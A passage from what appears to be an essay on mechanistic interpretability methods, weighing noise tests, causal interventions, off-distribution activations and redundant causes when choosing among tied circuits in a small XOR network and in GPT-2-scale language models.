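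The team computed the scores only on the four noise-free corners. XOR has eight ordered pairs of corners with opposite outputs, so a score that counts bits over those pairs has nine possible values, and a single pair can decide the ranking. Drawing the clean and corrupted inputs from noisy neighbourhoods of the corners would give finer scores and show whether #34 still ranks first away from them.

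### How much the win establishes

*How far can observation take us*, the second post, had already reported that #34 was ahead on bit agreement under noise. The interventions favor the same circuit, so this case is not an example of bit agreement choosing the wrong one. The team concludes that interventions can break ties that observation cannot, but their results show only that several further tests favor a circuit that already had a small lead of unknown reliability. The tests all used one trained network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement across many networks would be.

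A high completeness score does not rule out another good circuit in the rest of the model, because the test runs the whole remainder at once and can miss a working circuit inside it. Chen and colleagues found two GPT-2 circuits for indirect-object identification. When they removed the first and ran everything else, the model preferred the right name on only 46.2% of prompts, which is about chance. Yet the remainder included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and the second circuit alone scored 100%. The 96 missing edges may explain part of the failure, but interference from the thousands of additional edges is another likely cause.

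The choice of edges also remains open, because the leading edge variants of #34 tied on the counterfactual scores. The test itself may force this tie. If it replaces the activations of whole units in the full model, it never uses the edge mask, so circuits with the same units must score the same.

The team suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here, and turns to methods that analyse a network's weights, such as the decomposition of weight matrices by Bushnaq and colleagues. But there are simpler tests. An experimenter can test an individual edge by changing what one unit sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. The noise test itself might also separate the edge variants, because they compute different functions when run in isolation unless the extra edges happen to cancel.

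### States the model never reaches

One objection to extreme interventions is that they put the network into states that no input produces, so its response may have nothing to do with how it normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that combining ordinary values can cause the same problem. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at 1.41r from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

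The XOR network has the same problem. It has only two inputs, so the joint activations of its hidden units lie on a two-dimensional surface in activation space. Changing one second-layer unit alone will usually move the activations off that surface, even if the new value is ordinary for that unit. Computing the counterfactual scores also creates such mismatched activations, because it combines part of one run with part of another.

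Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. A pernicious departure can switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, the experimenter adds the average difference between two classes to the activations of two class-B inputs, and the network's decision changes to class A for both, as expected. But for one of them, the decision changes only because the intervention switches on a ReLU unit that is off for every natural input of either class.

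Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways of detecting such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in their benchmark. Switching them off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them. Distance from the model's natural activations was a poor way to detect this dependence. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism.

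Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They forced neurons there to stay within the range seen in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. This is reassuring, but the check rarely detects unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their usual range. When a planted pathway worked this way, the check detected at most 2.6% of cases at the same threshold. An optimised search for interventions is also riskier than a standard one. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when the search had to avoid the most obvious direction for subject-verb agreement, about 30% of its successes depended on out-of-range activity.

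Defenders of extreme interventions can reply that these interventions reveal dependence on the parts a circuit excludes. That matters if the claim is that those parts have no influence on the output, or that someone can safely edit them, but not if the claim is only that the circuit reproduces the model's outputs near the corners. Behaviour in unnatural states matters for editing because an edit can itself create such states. Grant and colleagues also hold that whether a departure from natural states is harmful depends on the claim. They recommend reporting departures that later layers don't ignore, and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

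*Poking and editing the circuits* argues that the excluded units matter in practice because different hardware can round numbers differently, which can shift activations anywhere in the network. These shifts are tiny, so the test with normal values outside the circuit, which both leading circuits passed, is more relevant to them than the test with extreme values, which every circuit failed.

### Causes that single interventions miss

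Interventions can also miss parts that matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes how this happens when two causes are each enough to produce an effect. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, the bottle still breaks when either one is stopped, so stopping one person at a time reveals no cause. In the model with identical units, setting either unit to zero lowers the logit from 3 to 1.5 but leaves the output bit at 1. Removing one unit at a time and comparing output bits would therefore show neither unit to be necessary.

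Measuring the logit solves the problem here because it shows each unit's contribution. Mueller acknowledges that redundant causes in neural networks are often additive in this way, and that nobody had yet demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in large language models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER gates in a circuit. In those terms, the identical units form an ADDER gate if we measure the logit and an OR gate if we measure the bit.

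But logits are not always enough in a tanh network, because hidden units can saturate. Suppose two units each contribute 3 to the input of a tanh unit in the next layer. Together they give tanh(6), which is almost 1, and either alone gives tanh(3) = 0.995. Removing one barely changes the activation, but removing both takes it to 0.

Mueller proposes changing combinations of components. An XOR network with two hidden layers of three units has only 63 nonempty combinations of hidden units, so an experimenter can try them all. But the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 have 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and for large models Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time. He also recommends both removing a component where it is active and activating it where it is normally inactive. Activating it can reveal a redundant cause, because the output may respond to that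 cause when the other is absent.

In a chain of causes, changing unit A may change unit B, and changing B may change the output, even though changing A does not change the output. In Mueller's example, a boulder makes a hiker duck and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not save the hiker's life. Testing each edge of a circuit separately therefore does not show that the whole path carries an effect. Two circuits may also score the same on every output measure but compute an intermediate value differently. To distinguish them, one has to measure their effects on that intermediate unit.

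A circuit may also pass a necessity test without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components passed such tests, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as their own. If two tied circuits are both necessary, the experimenter should check whether one of them is necessary only because it contains parts that every task needs.

### When to stop, intervene or report a set

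For XOR and language models alike, the choice depends on what the explanation is supposed to support.

1. Compare the tied circuits with each other, using the same noisy inputs. If n draws produce no difference in their bits, the circuits differ on at most about 3/n of such inputs, and more noise is unlikely to separate them by their bits. If the circuits often differ but match the model equally often, sample more inputs from the places where they differ. For a language model, also try other variants of the task, because *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that circuits from one variant often fail on another.

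2. Stop at noise if the claim concerns only the model's outputs on the tested kind of input. Any of the tied circuits supports that claim, and one can use the smallest for convenience, as long as the report mentions the others.

3. Intervene if the claim is about which parts the model uses or what will happen when somebody edits it. Record the activations of every unit on the noisy inputs and use those as the replacement values, so that each value is one the unit can take. Change units inside and outside the circuit, in combinations as well as singly, and report each condition separately. For extreme values, report how far an activation has to move before the output changes.

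4. If changes outside the circuits show that all of them are incomplete, test their union. It may respond as the model does, as with the identical units, or it may do worse because the added parts interfere.

5. Choose one circuit only if it leads on the interventions that bear on the claim, by a margin fixed in advance, and name those interventions. Otherwise report a set of circuits.

A set of circuits is easier to use if the report separates the shared parts from the interchangeable ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. For the copying task, the edges shared by most word-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. But a shared core may not exist. As Chen and colleagues collected 20 good circuits for indirect-object identification, the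 set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three. In such a case, the report should list the circuits and not call any edge essential.

The evidence so far supports reporting the units of #34 as the leading candidate for the XOR network, and reporting its tied edge variants together as a set.
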